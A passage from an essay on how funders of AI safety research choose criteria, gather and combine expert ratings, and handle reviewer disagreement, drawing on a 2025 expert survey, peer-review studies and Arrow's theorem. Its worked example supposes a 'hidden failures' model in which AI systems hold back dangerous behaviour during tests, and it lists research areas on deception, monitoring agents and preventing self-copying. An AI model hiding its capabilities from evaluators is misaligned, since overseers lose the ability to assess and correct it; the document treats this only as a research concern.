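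Karnofsky accepted more risk. He lived with friends from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and considered some of them his best advisers. He argued that excluding them could make Open Philanthropy miss some of the few projects that would account for most of its impact. His safeguards were to disclose relationships to decision-makers, look hard for opposing views and consult colleagues who had no connection with the applicant. These help only if the person in charge can set a friendship aside once it has been disclosed. A rubric would make favouritism a little harder, because a grantmaker would have to give a friend's weak proposal a high mark on a specific point, but it wouldn't help if the criteria already suited the friend's kind of work.

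Donors also limit a grantmaker's discretion. Hazell found that they sometimes have firm preferences against work that their grantmakers would like to support. In late 2024 a senior member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team said that Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's largest source of money, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre policy advocacy. The team recommended such work to other donors. Donors are entitled to preferences, but an applicant who doesn't know about them can spend months improving a proposal that had no chance of being funded.

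AI companies have a more direct interest in which research gets done. The Alignment Project's coalition includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money. A company could reasonably prefer methods that make its products safe enough to sell over research that might show they shouldn't be sold. AISI keeps its final panel independent of the research sponsors who coach applicants, but that rule doesn't cover the companies. The guidance also has no rule for when a company should withdraw from a decision. Since each funder may use its own criteria, a low score given for commercial reasons would be hard to tell from one given for scientific reasons.

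There are good arguments for involving the companies, whose staff know how the most advanced systems are trained, can tell whether a proposed method would be practical, and would have to adopt it. A sensible compromise would let the companies comment on feasibility and actionability but keep them out of decisions on proposals to test or criticise their own systems. AISI could also publish which funder paid for which project and on what criteria. Recusal is harder to arrange for reviewers, because many specialists able to judge such proposals have worked for one of the companies or taken its money, or hope to.

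## Collecting expert ratings, and what they measure

Once a funder has settled its criteria, it usually asks specialists to score each proposal or research area against them. The scores depend on the work, but also on who the raters are, how the question is worded, and whether the raters have talked to one another.

### The 2025 expert survey

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate areas of technical AI safety research and used the ratings to rank them. They say nobody had done this before. The team, led from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, many of them first authors of papers the team had picked to illustrate the areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people answered, which is 10.3 per cent, not the 10.6 per cent published in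 error. About half of those who answered were academics, and only one reported working mainly for a government.

Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them, skipping any they didn't know well. They rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The *importance* statement was that solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The *tractability* statement was that about $10 million of additional, targeted funding over the next two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied an area's two average ratings to get its *promise*, which can be at most 25. They left out 29 areas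 with fewer than three ratings on either statement and ranked the other 76.

| Top five areas | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities appear as AI systems grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
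| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Tests and monitoring dominate the top of the list, and machine learning theory is at the bottom. The hypothetical test of hacking ability from earlier sections belongs to the fifth-ranked area. The hypothetical theorem about safe behaviour in new situations fits best under the theoretical foundations of deep learning, which came 68th with a promise score of 8.89. The theorem would do better than the test on AISI's relevance criterion, so a funder that followed the survey would probably choose differently from the Alignment Project.

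O'Brien and colleagues also listed areas that scored at least 4 for importance but much less for tractability.

| Important but harder areas | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to AI systems and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |
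| Preventing a system from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting a system's weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Running systems in sealed computing environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting altered systems or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a system to report what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which weaker systems help to train stronger ones | 4.00 | 3.22 |

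Their summary describes eight such areas as "not tractable", but the table has nine. The label is too strong, because only two of the nine averaged below 3, the neutral rating. The area on how language models reason is also among the 15 that they call most promising, even though they say they required an average of at least 4 on both statements. Exactly 15 areas meet that condition, but the published list leaves out two of them, "pluralistic value alignment" and "transparency, information asymmetries, and communication protocols", and includes two that don't meet it.

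The ratings were close together in some areas and far apart in others. O'Brien and colleagues measured this spread by the variance, averaged over the two statements.

| Strongest agreement | Variance | Strongest disagreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 0.29 | Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.80 |
| Security of systems with many AI agents | 0.34 | Analysing features and circuits in neural networks | 2.56 |
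| Validating interpretability methods | 0.44 | Datacentre security | 2.21 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 0.45 | Limiting AI systems' ability to do harmful tasks | 2.00 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 0.47 | Making hardware tamper-proof | 1.95 |

Raters disagreed most about the area that includes Dalrymple's guaranteed-safe AI, and second most about the area that includes reverse engineering neural networks. Both approaches depend on strong assumptions about how much people can prove or understand about AI systems. The seven or eight people who rated interpretability mostly agreed that researchers should validate its methods, but they split sharply over analysing circuits. The split is therefore more likely to reflect different understandings of the problem than some raters being stricter than others.

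An average hides such a split. Verifiable architectures had an average tractability of 3.33 on a scale of 1 to 5, but the variance was 2.97, which is a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so some of the 12 raters must have been enthusiastic and others dismissive. The average alone looks like mild approval from everyone, and a funder who saw only the area's rank, 45th of 76, might conclude that nobody felt strongly about it.

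### What respondents had no way to say

To rate the statement about importance, respondents have to imagine that people have already implemented the solutions. This assumes an answer to question 4 on the form for comparing proposals, which is about who would use the result and for what decision. A respondent who thinks companies will ignore the results of capability tests could still give those tests a 5.

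The threshold for severe harm is also low compared with what some funders fear. Work that would prevent an accident with 200 deaths and work that would prevent human extinction could both earn a 5, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, would value them very differently. A 5 means that the respondent strongly agrees the benefit would be "significant", not that the benefit is large. The top area has about four and a half times the promise of the bottom one, but it isn't necessarily four and a half times as good a use of money.

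The tractability statement disadvantages slow or expensive work. Embedded agency, a branch of agent foundations about systems that are part of the world they reason about, ranked 59th, with an importance of 3.55 and a tractability of 3.09. A respondent could believe that only such theory will work in the end and still doubt that two years would bring measurable advances. For security engineering, the problem is the budget, since $10 million may be too little to make much difference. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest larger programmes lasting two to five years for security. The order might have changed a good deal if they had asked about $200 million over ten years.

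Neither statement covered the harm that research could do. One respondent, commenting on the area that came first, worried that forecasting new abilities would also help people build them, which might cancel out the safety benefit. This comment had no effect on the area's score.

The ranking is still reasonable for deciding where $10 million might bring visible progress within two years, which is the purpose its definitions describe. It is much weaker evidence about what the whole field should work on.

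### Different juries for different areas

No respondent rated all the areas. The survey collected 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area, but these were unevenly distributed. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, while only three rated the importance of the area that ranked first. A funder comparing two areas from different categories is usually comparing the opinions of two different groups, and nobody knows which group was stricter.

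Fairly small differences in how strict raters are would change the ranking. Pluralistic value alignment averaged 4 on both statements and came 19th, with a promise of 16. If its raters had each scored it half a point higher on both statements, it would have come second, with a promise of 20.25 (4.5 × 4.5).

The position of the top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, is just as fragile. All three of its importance ratings were 5s. If one had been a 4, the average would have been 4.67 and the promise 19.83, and the area would have dropped from first to third. A 3 would have dropped it to sixth.

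People who choose which areas to rate may favour their own work. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this, but the results give some evidence against a simple bias. The three people who rated the theory of deep learning gave its four areas average importance scores of only 2 to 2.67, which suggests that specialists can find their subject interesting without expecting it to prevent disasters.

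Relying on volunteers also left large gaps. None of the areas under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy or the safety of systems other than language models got enough ratings to be ranked. These five categories account for 24 of the 29 unranked areas. They are unranked because few people with the relevant expertise replied, not because experts thought them unimportant. Respondents also named 16 research directions that were not on the list.

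O'Brien and colleagues highlight that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or more on both statements. A figure this high could arise even if respondents approved of only a minority of the areas they rated. Someone who rates ten areas in their own field, with a 30 per cent chance of approving each, has a 97 per cent chance of approving at least one if the ratings are independent.

### Asking how many times better

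Raters using a scale from 1 to 5 can't express the view that one project is a thousand times as valuable as another. In 2022 Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, asked people for such ratios directly in two small experiments.

In the earlier one, reported by Sempere in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers compared 15 pieces of research in pairs. The pieces ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The researchers ranked them in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. One researcher rated their top piece about 100,000 times as valuable as their bottom one, while for another the ratio was several trillion.

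The researchers also contradicted themselves. One judged document M to be twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. These ratios imply that M is 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly he said 33. He had spent only an hour or two on the exercise, and Sempere thought more time would have helped. A colleague who kept consistency in mind did better, though for one pair even his direct and implied ratios differed, with one being 10 and the other 50,000.

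Sempere then had six researchers judge nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 (*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*). The grants were four years old, so the researchers could take some of the results into account. He asked them to estimate how much difference each grant had made, allowing for the chance that the project would have found other money, and to give each answer as a range they were 90 per cent sure of.

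The researchers used two methods. In the first, they compared pairs of grants in an app, as before. In the second, they sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with a reference grant in its group, and compared the reference grants with a common standard, a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing both sets of results, they gave a best guess. About a month later, they discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the grants.

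A researcher's two initial ranges for the same grant often did not overlap, as if they had answered "between 10 and 100" with one method and "between 500 and 1,000" with the other. At least one range must have been wrong, although each was supposed to have a 90 per cent chance of being right. A funder that used only one method would not have noticed the inconsistency.

After the discussion, the researchers' ranges mostly overlapped. For one grant, four of the six ranges lay between 20 and 233, another ran from −16 to 54, and the widest ran from 0.1 to 1,000. This overlap shows only weak agreement, because the widest range would overlap with almost anything, and the researcher who answered −16 to 54 thought the grant might have done harm.

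### Learning or social pressure

Sempere considers whether the researchers converged because they learned from one another, for example by deferring to whoever knew most about each grant, or because of social pressure. He regards the convergence as weak evidence that the final estimates are accurate, citing a theorem by Robert Aumann which implies that rational people who start with the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. But people with different models of the problem do not start with the same beliefs. If they come to agree within an hour, they may have found an important fact, or they may have stopped arguing without resolving their disagreement.

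The experiment can't distinguish between the explanations, and it's unclear how much of the convergence came from the discussion. The final agreement was between different people, so it isn't directly comparable to the initial mismatch between two estimates by one person. The format had also changed, and people dividing about 100 units have less room to differ than people who can name any ratio. The participants were friends or colleagues of Sempere's, and at least four of the six had taken part in his earlier experiment, so they may already have thought alike.

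Research on grant panels gives more reason to suspect social pressure. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2017) had four panels of experienced reviewers discuss the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Members of each panel agreed more after the discussion, but the panels agreed less with one another. If discussion mainly helped reviewers find the right score, the panels should have moved closer together. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) similarly report that, in studies of larger panels, discussion reduced disagreement without making the final scores more reliable.

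The group in Sempere's experiment probably did learn something from the discussion, since some members knew more than others about the events being discussed. He suggests checking the result by having a separate group estimate the same grants independently. An easier check would be to give some raters only the facts and arguments from the discussion, with the names and numbers removed. If their estimates changed as much as the participants' did, the information was probably responsible. One of Sempere's researchers did read the notes instead of attending, but one person is too few to draw a conclusion from. A funder should keep the scores from before a discussion, because without them nobody can tell how far apart the reviewers originally were.

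### Showing the steps

Sempere came to prefer a slower method for important decisions, in which the estimator breaks the value of a grant into steps and puts a number on each. He tried it on a $429,770 grant to the Oxford research group now called GovAI to study the global politics of AI. One of his six researchers had initially estimated that this grant accounted for 71 per cent of the combined value of all nine grants.

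He assumed a 12 per cent chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, before 2030. If so, there was a 30 per cent chance that it would be built in Britain, and then a 90 per cent chance that the builder would be DeepMind, where the group's director had taken a senior post. In that case, the group's work would raise the probability of a good outcome from 50 to 55 per cent. Sempere concluded that the group had reduced existential risk by about 0.081 percentage points, but his inputs give twice as much:

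0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or about 0.16 percentage points

He may have also multiplied by the initial 50 per cent, which would produce his figure. That would be a mistake, because the rise from 50 to 55 per cent already accounts for the starting point.

Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges, such as 1 to 30 per cent for AGI before 2030, and reported an answer of 0.52 percentage points, but gave it as 0.72 a few lines later. With the probability distribution his software uses, the ranges give an average of about 0.052 percentage points, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point.

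None of this changes his conclusion that the grant was excellent value. He relies on a colleague's estimate that a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be worth at least $100 million, and by that standard even the lowest figure is worth over a thousand times the grant. But errors of a factor of two or ten could easily reverse the order of two good grants. Readers can find these errors, and dispute particular assumptions such as the 30 per cent for Britain, only because Sempere published every step. They could not check an unexplained judgement that one grant had 71 per cent of the value.

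The experiment took 20 to 40 hours of work, or roughly three to five hours per grant by Sempere's estimate. A funder could do this for a shortlist, but perhaps not for hundreds of applications.

### How often reviewers agree

Studies of ordinary grant review show how much noise to expect even when reviewers are experienced and use the same criteria. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues analysed 43 reviewers' assessments of 25 applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. However, all 25 had eventually won NIH funding, so the sample lacked the very weak applications on which reviewers would easily agree.

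A much larger study avoids the narrow selection. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review, this was between 0.18 and 0.29, so most of the variation came from something else. An average of several reviews is more reliable, because some of the errors cancel out. If *r* is the reliability of one review, the reliability of the average of *k* reviews is

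*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

The funders averaged between 3.5 and 4.7 reviews per application, which gave reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. They would have needed 8 to 14 reviews to reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability. The same formula can help estimate how much to trust the 2025 survey of AI safety research. Nobody has measured the reliability of a single rating in that survey, but if it were 0.25, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of 0.5 and the average of 16 would have 0.84.

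Hesselberg and colleagues found that correcting scores for strict and lenient reviewers, as funders often do to reduce disagreement, would have reduced it by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Disagreement was also about 15 per cent higher among reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject than among general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The specialists may have seen real difficulties that the others missed, or been given harder applications.

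Pina, Hren and Marušić found high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assessed applications to the European Union's Marie Curie research programme. They suggest that the generally high quality of the proposals was one reason. But reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high mark will agree closely without doing much to distinguish the best proposals from the others. In the Norwegian study, the funder whose reviewers disagreed least also had the lowest reliability, because its scores were so close together.

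The nearest comparison to AI safety research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers sent some papers to two independent committees without telling the reviewers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9 per cent) in 2014 and 203 of 882 (23.0 per cent) in 2021. If both committees in 2021 had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent of them. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who ran the 2021 experiment, calculate in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

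The senior reviewers on those committees later saw what the other committee had written. In 48 per cent of their replies, they said the paper was a borderline case and there had been no real disagreement. In 45 per cent they stood by their own decision, and in 7 per cent they thought the other committee was right. Some committees had disagreed about the value of a contribution, while in other cases one committee had found a serious flaw that the other missed. More reviewers, or more careful ones, will find more flaws, but they won't settle a disagreement about what is valuable.

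Newer evidence is weaker. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) uses public scores to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of papers at ICLR, another machine learning conference. The estimates show no clear trend between 2017 and 2025, but the method underestimated disagreement in one of two checks against the 2021 experiment.

The most worrying result for funders is that review committees agree less on which papers to accept when they accept a smaller share. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that if NeurIPS had accepted about 34 per cent of papers, the other committee would have rejected 43 per cent of those one committee accepted. This figure rises to 63 per cent at an acceptance rate of 16 per cent, and it was 89 per cent for the top 3 per cent, which the conference singled out for special presentation. The Alignment Project funded only about 7 per cent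 of its applications, so if its reviewers were only as consistent as those at NeurIPS, a second set of reviewers would have chosen mostly different projects. The comparison is rough, because AISI coached the shortlisted applicants and reviewed their full proposals in depth, and no one has tested its consistency.

Reviewers are better at recognising weak work than strong work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82 per cent of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33 to 35 per cent for the best. Funders can therefore rely on scores more for eliminating poor applications than for ranking good ones. They should tell applicants who narrowly missed the cut that they came close, because another panel might well have funded them.

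Reviewers may also miss proposals that could do harm. In 2021, the two NeurIPS committees each flagged 22 or 23 of the duplicated papers for an ethics review, but they agreed on only three. A funder who relies on ordinary reviewers to notice that a project might speed up dangerous AI should expect them to miss cases too, and would do better to have someone check every proposal for such risks.

### When applicants review one another

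More reviews would make the scores more reliable, but funders struggle to find people to write them. Under *distributed peer review*, anyone who applies for money must also review other applications to the same call. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder of research, is trying this in 2026 for work on explainable AI. This work aims to help people understand how AI systems reach their outputs, and it overlaps with interpretability. According to UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the call has £12.05 million for awards of up to £602,500 and closes on 20 October.

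UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* sets out the rules. Each team names one or two members as reviewers and has three weeks to assess about eight applications. The reviewers comment under five headings, including the balance of risk and reward, and give each application an overall score from 1 (poor) to 6 (exceptional). If they miss the deadline without a good reason, UKRI rejects their team's application.

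Applicants have an incentive to mark their rivals down. UKRI therefore divides the applications into two pools, and teams in one pool review only applications from the other. It ranks each pool separately by average score, so a harsh reviewer cannot improve their own position in the ranking. The software that assigns reviews also keeps applications away from reviewers at the same institution and prevents two teams from reviewing each other, which makes it harder to trade favours. Moderators look for reviewers who give low scores without explaining why, and can recommend that UKRI ignore their reviews.

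UKRI then sorts the applications into three tiers: priority for funding, considered for funding, and not considered for funding. It may depart from the ranking to spread the money across subjects, regions and types of institution, or to avoid duplicating its other investments.

Each team writes about eight reviews, so each application should receive about eight. It is not known whether applicants are as reliable as the Norwegian reviewers. If they are, the average score would have a reliability of 0.64 to 0.77, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the Norwegian funders. UKRI reports positive results from earlier trials elsewhere, including at the European Southern Observatory, and its own Metascience Unit will evaluate this trial. UKRI already plans to use the method more widely for calls that attract many applications.

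The extra work falls on applicants, most of whom will not get a grant. UKRI (2026) concedes in its equality assessment that project leaders will have more to do than usual. It has shortened the applications and reviews, and lets a second team member share the reviewing. For a call as popular as the Alignment Project's, the saving in reviewers' time could be large.

Distributed review is less suitable for choosing between agendas. People who apply for money to make AI explainable presumably think explainability is worth paying for, so their scores can help UKRI find the best projects on that subject but not decide whether the subject deserves £12 million. A broader call would have a different problem. Suppose 70 teams propose tests of AI systems and 10 propose mathematical theory. If UKRI assigned the reviews at random, a theory proposal would get about seven of its eight reviews from people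 who build tests, and its score would depend heavily on their opinion of theory. UKRI could instead send theory proposals only to theorists, but then each agenda would have its own group of reviewers, as in the 2025 survey, and a 5 from one group might not mean the same as a 5 from another.

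## Combining judgements that rest on different models

Even if reviewers never made mistakes, a funder would still have to combine judgements that rest on different models of the problem, and several obvious ways of doing this go wrong. In an invented example, four teams ask for the same amount of money. One would test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, one would do interpretability research, and one would work on the mathematical theory of learning. The last would write a further benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing AI systems' ordinary skills. The reviewers take three models seriously:

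- *Early failures*: dangerous behaviour appears in mild forms first, and developers can fix it.
- *Hidden failures*: AI systems may hide dangerous behaviour while people are testing them.
- *New architecture*: developers switch to a different kind of AI system before the danger arrives.

For each model, the reviewers suppose that it is true and mark how useful each proposal would be, from 0 (no use) to 10.

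| Proposal | Early failures | Hidden failures | New architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Theory | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Further benchmark | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Evaluations get a mark of only 1 under hidden failures because systems would hold back on these tests. Systems would have less reason to hold back on ordinary questions, so the benchmark gets a slightly higher mark. Interpretability tools built for today's networks would lose most of their value if the architecture changed. For simplicity, this example assumes that the reviewers agree on all twelve marks and disagree only about which model is right.

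### A majority vote that goes in a circle

The funder could compare the proposals in pairs, giving each model one vote. Evaluations beat interpretability by two to one because they score higher under the early-failures and new-architecture models. Interpretability beats theory by two to one, under the early-failures and hidden-failures models. But theory beats evaluations by two to one, under the hidden-failures and new-architecture models. Whichever proposal the funder picks, another scores higher under two of the three models. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

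Holding the votes one after another only hides the problem. If the first vote is between evaluations and interpretability, and the winner then goes up against theory, theory wins. If the first vote is between theory and evaluations, interpretability wins. The proposal left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses the result.

When a funder awards points for each proposal's rank under each model, a losing proposal can affect whether another one wins. Suppose a proposal gets three points for coming first under a model, two for second, one for third and none for last. Interpretability gets 6 points, evaluations and theory get 5 each, and the benchmark gets 2. If the benchmark team withdraws and the funder awards two points, one and none for the remaining places, the other three proposals tie on 3 points each. Interpretability won only because the benchmark,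 which ranks below it under every model, was included. An applicant could exploit this by getting a friend to submit a slightly worse version of the same project.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some such defect. He considered rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and produce one overall ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles. He asked such a rule to meet four conditions:

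- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an overall ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

When two or more voters choose among three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first because some sets of rankings produce a cycle. The points system fails independence. A funder who always followed the hidden-failures model, and used the others only to break ties, would meet every condition except non-dictatorship.

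In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) applied Arrow's theorem to scientists choosing between theories. He treated Kuhn's five values as the voters, each with its own ranking of the theories. The ranking for simplicity, for example, runs from the simplest theory to the least simple. He found all four of the theorem's conditions reasonable here too. For example, a theory that does better on every value should rank higher overall, and the order of two theories should not depend on how a third performs. It follows that no rule that meets all four conditions can combine the separate rankings into an overall one. This differs from Kuhn's complaint, which was that there were too many reasonable ways to balance the values.

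Okasha examined several ways to avoid the impossibility result. Majority voting meets the conditions when there are only two options, but scientists often have more, as when they compare many climate models. An empiricist might let accuracy decide the ranking and use simplicity only to break ties. Okasha's main objection is that data contain errors, so a theory that fits every data point exactly also fits the errors. Looking only for the best option, without ranking the rest, doesn't help much either, because similar impossibility results hold under fairly mild assumptions.

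The theorem applies whenever a funder combines rankings, whether they come from models, reviewers or criteria. For example, it would apply if the funder ranked every proposal separately for feasibility, innovation and relevance and then merged the three lists.

### Using scores as well as ranks

A ranking leaves out the size of the differences. Evaluations lead interpretability by 8 to 5 under early failures and trail by 1 to 9 under hidden failures, but a majority vote gives both results equal weight. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result depends on this loss of information. Some rules meet the four conditions if voters give scores that are comparable from one voter to another.

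Scores must be comparable between voters. Knowing how much each voter prefers each option is not enough if every voter uses a different scale, just as 30 degrees means different things in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is a particular problem for Kuhn's values. As Okasha points out, it is hard to see what could justify saying that one theory's advantage in simplicity is larger than another's advantage in accuracy. For fruitfulness, it may not even be possible to compare the sizes of two advantages within that single value.

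The models in the example are easier to deal with, because they make rival claims about the same world. The reviewers could express usefulness under every model in one unit, such as expected deaths prevented, and then weight it by their *credence* in the model, the probability they give it. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the credences and *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are a proposal's scores, then

expected usefulness = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*u*₃

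| Credences (early failures, hidden failures, new architecture) | Evaluations | Interpretability | Theory | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 4.67 | **5.33** | 5.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **6.0** | 5.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 | **6.0** | 2.2 |

The proposals are now ranked by a single number, so the ranking can't contain a cycle, whatever the credences. But any of the three main proposals can come first, depending on what the funder believes about AI risk.

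The formula also assumes that the reviewers used the same scale. Suppose those who scored usefulness under new architecture were strict, and their scores should be 1.5 times as high. At equal credences, theory then comes first with 6.33, ahead of interpretability with 5.67 and evaluations with 5.5. Raising those scores by just over 17 per cent would be enough to put theory first. Multiplying them by 1.5 has the same effect on the order as raising the credence in new architecture from 33 to 43 per cent, so a funder who saw only the totals couldn't tell whether the order reflected how strictly reviewers marked or how likely new architecture was thought to be.

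Reviewers can also count the same doubt twice. A reviewer who thinks a change of architecture is unlikely may give every proposal in that column a low mark, and the formula then lowers those marks again by applying a low credence. Reviewers need clear instructions to suppose that the model is true when they give marks. They should also leave some credence for the possibility that all three models are wrong. If they leave none, they are assuming that this possibility wouldn't favour any of the proposals.

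Multiplying the scores instead of adding them avoids part of the scale problem. The products are 90 for interpretability, 48 for theory, 40 for evaluations and 12 for the benchmark. If all the scores under one model are 1.5 times as high, every product rises by half and the order stays the same. This works because the scores have a true zero, which means "no use". Okasha notes that ratio scales of this kind permit an escape from Arrow's theorem as long as no score is negative. (The ratings behind the "promise" score in the 2025 expert survey have no such zero.)

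Multiplying scores has serious drawbacks for a funder, though. A proposal that is useless under one model scores zero overall, even if it would be invaluable under the others. The method also gives wrong results for research that could do harm, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

Scientists already use rules that escape the theorem because they require numerical values, which carry more information than rankings. Okasha gives two examples. Bayesian statisticians rank hypotheses by multiplying each one's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The Akaike criterion, a rule for choosing between statistical models, takes the logarithm of the second probability and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters, which penalises complexity.

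Critics have disputed whether scientists in general can use this escape. Jacob Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2015, a reply with the same main title), argues that the case for richer information is not compelling when the voters are scientific values. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees with Okasha that missing information causes the trouble, but denies that it is missing from the rule's inputs. Pairwise comparison discards some of the information in those inputs. The three two-to-one results in the example could also have come from voters whose individual preferences were circular, so a rule that looks at one pair at a time can't detect that the ranking under each model was consistent.

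Verbal grades may also provide comparable information. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes judging theories in terms that mean the same for every value, so that "good" for simplicity counts as much as "good" for accuracy. Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, also uses grades. But someone still has to choose how to combine them. In the example, theory has the highest middle grade, at 6 against 5 for both evaluations and interpretability, but interpretability has the highest average.

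Okasha concludes that scientists who escape Arrow's problem, of having no acceptable rule for choosing between theories, may then face Kuhn's, of having too many. A funder is better off when reviewers disagree about facts, because decision theory offers well-known arguments for weighting uncertain outcomes by their probability. If the reviewers disagree about what to value, such as preventing extinction or preventing terrorist attacks, these arguments don't supply the weights.

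### Restricting the possible rankings

In 2015 the philosopher Michael Morreau challenged Okasha's use of the theorem by rejecting the condition of unrestricted domain. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories do not change, so whichever is simpler will always be simpler, and astronomers choosing between them don't need a rule that would also work if the other theory were simpler. Since Kuhn's values can rank the rival theories in only a few ways, an acceptable rule may exist. Okasha had considered such restrictions in 2011 and found them unpromising, because he saw little reason to think that fixed trade-offs between the values always exist. He has since replied to both Morreau and Stegenga.

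Morreau's point applies to a single funding decision, because a proposal's content mostly determines what it would achieve under a given model. A tool that reads today's networks will rank low under a model that assumes a new architecture, whoever does the ranking. However, a funder usually wants a rule it can also apply to next year's proposals, which nobody has written yet. The rankings in the example also already produce a cycle under majority voting, and ruling out other rankings doesn't remove it.

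Funders can check whether they have this problem. If an odd number of voters rank three options without ties, and one option never comes last, majority voting cannot produce a cycle. Here, evaluations, interpretability and theory each come last under one of the models. If the reviewers decided that theory would be fairly useful under early failures, and raised its mark there from 1 to 6, it would no longer come last under any model and would beat both of the others.

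### Leaving some proposals unranked

A funder can also do without a complete ranking. Interpretability scores higher than the benchmark under every model (5 to 4 under early failures, 9 to 3 under hidden failures and 2 to 1 under new architecture), so in decision theory terms it *dominates* the benchmark. Its expected usefulness is higher for any set of credences, even if the reviewers used a different scale for each model. The funder can therefore judge interpretability the better investment of the two without deciding which model is right.

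Dominance orders only one of the six pairs in the example. But rough agreement about the credences settles more, provided that the scores are comparable:

- Evaluations lead interpretability by 3 points under both early failures and new architecture, and trail by 8 under hidden failures. The choice between them therefore depends only on the credence in hidden failures. Interpretability is better if this is above 3/11, or about 27 per cent.
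- Interpretability beats theory if the credence in new architecture is below 33 per cent, and theory wins if it is above 40 per cent. In between, the answer depends on how the remaining credence is divided.
- The benchmark comes last for anyone who gives each model a credence of less than one half.

Reviewers who all put the probability of hidden failures between 30 and 45 per cent would rank interpretability above evaluations, even if they disagreed completely about the other two models. They could spend the rest of the meeting discussing how likely a new architecture is.

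If reviewers differ more widely, these calculations can't settle the funder's choice. The funder must then use another consideration, such as the quality of the teams, or spread the money across agendas. It could also pick one of the proposals that no other proposal dominates, which is defensible as long as it doesn't tell the unsuccessful applicants that their proposals ranked lower.

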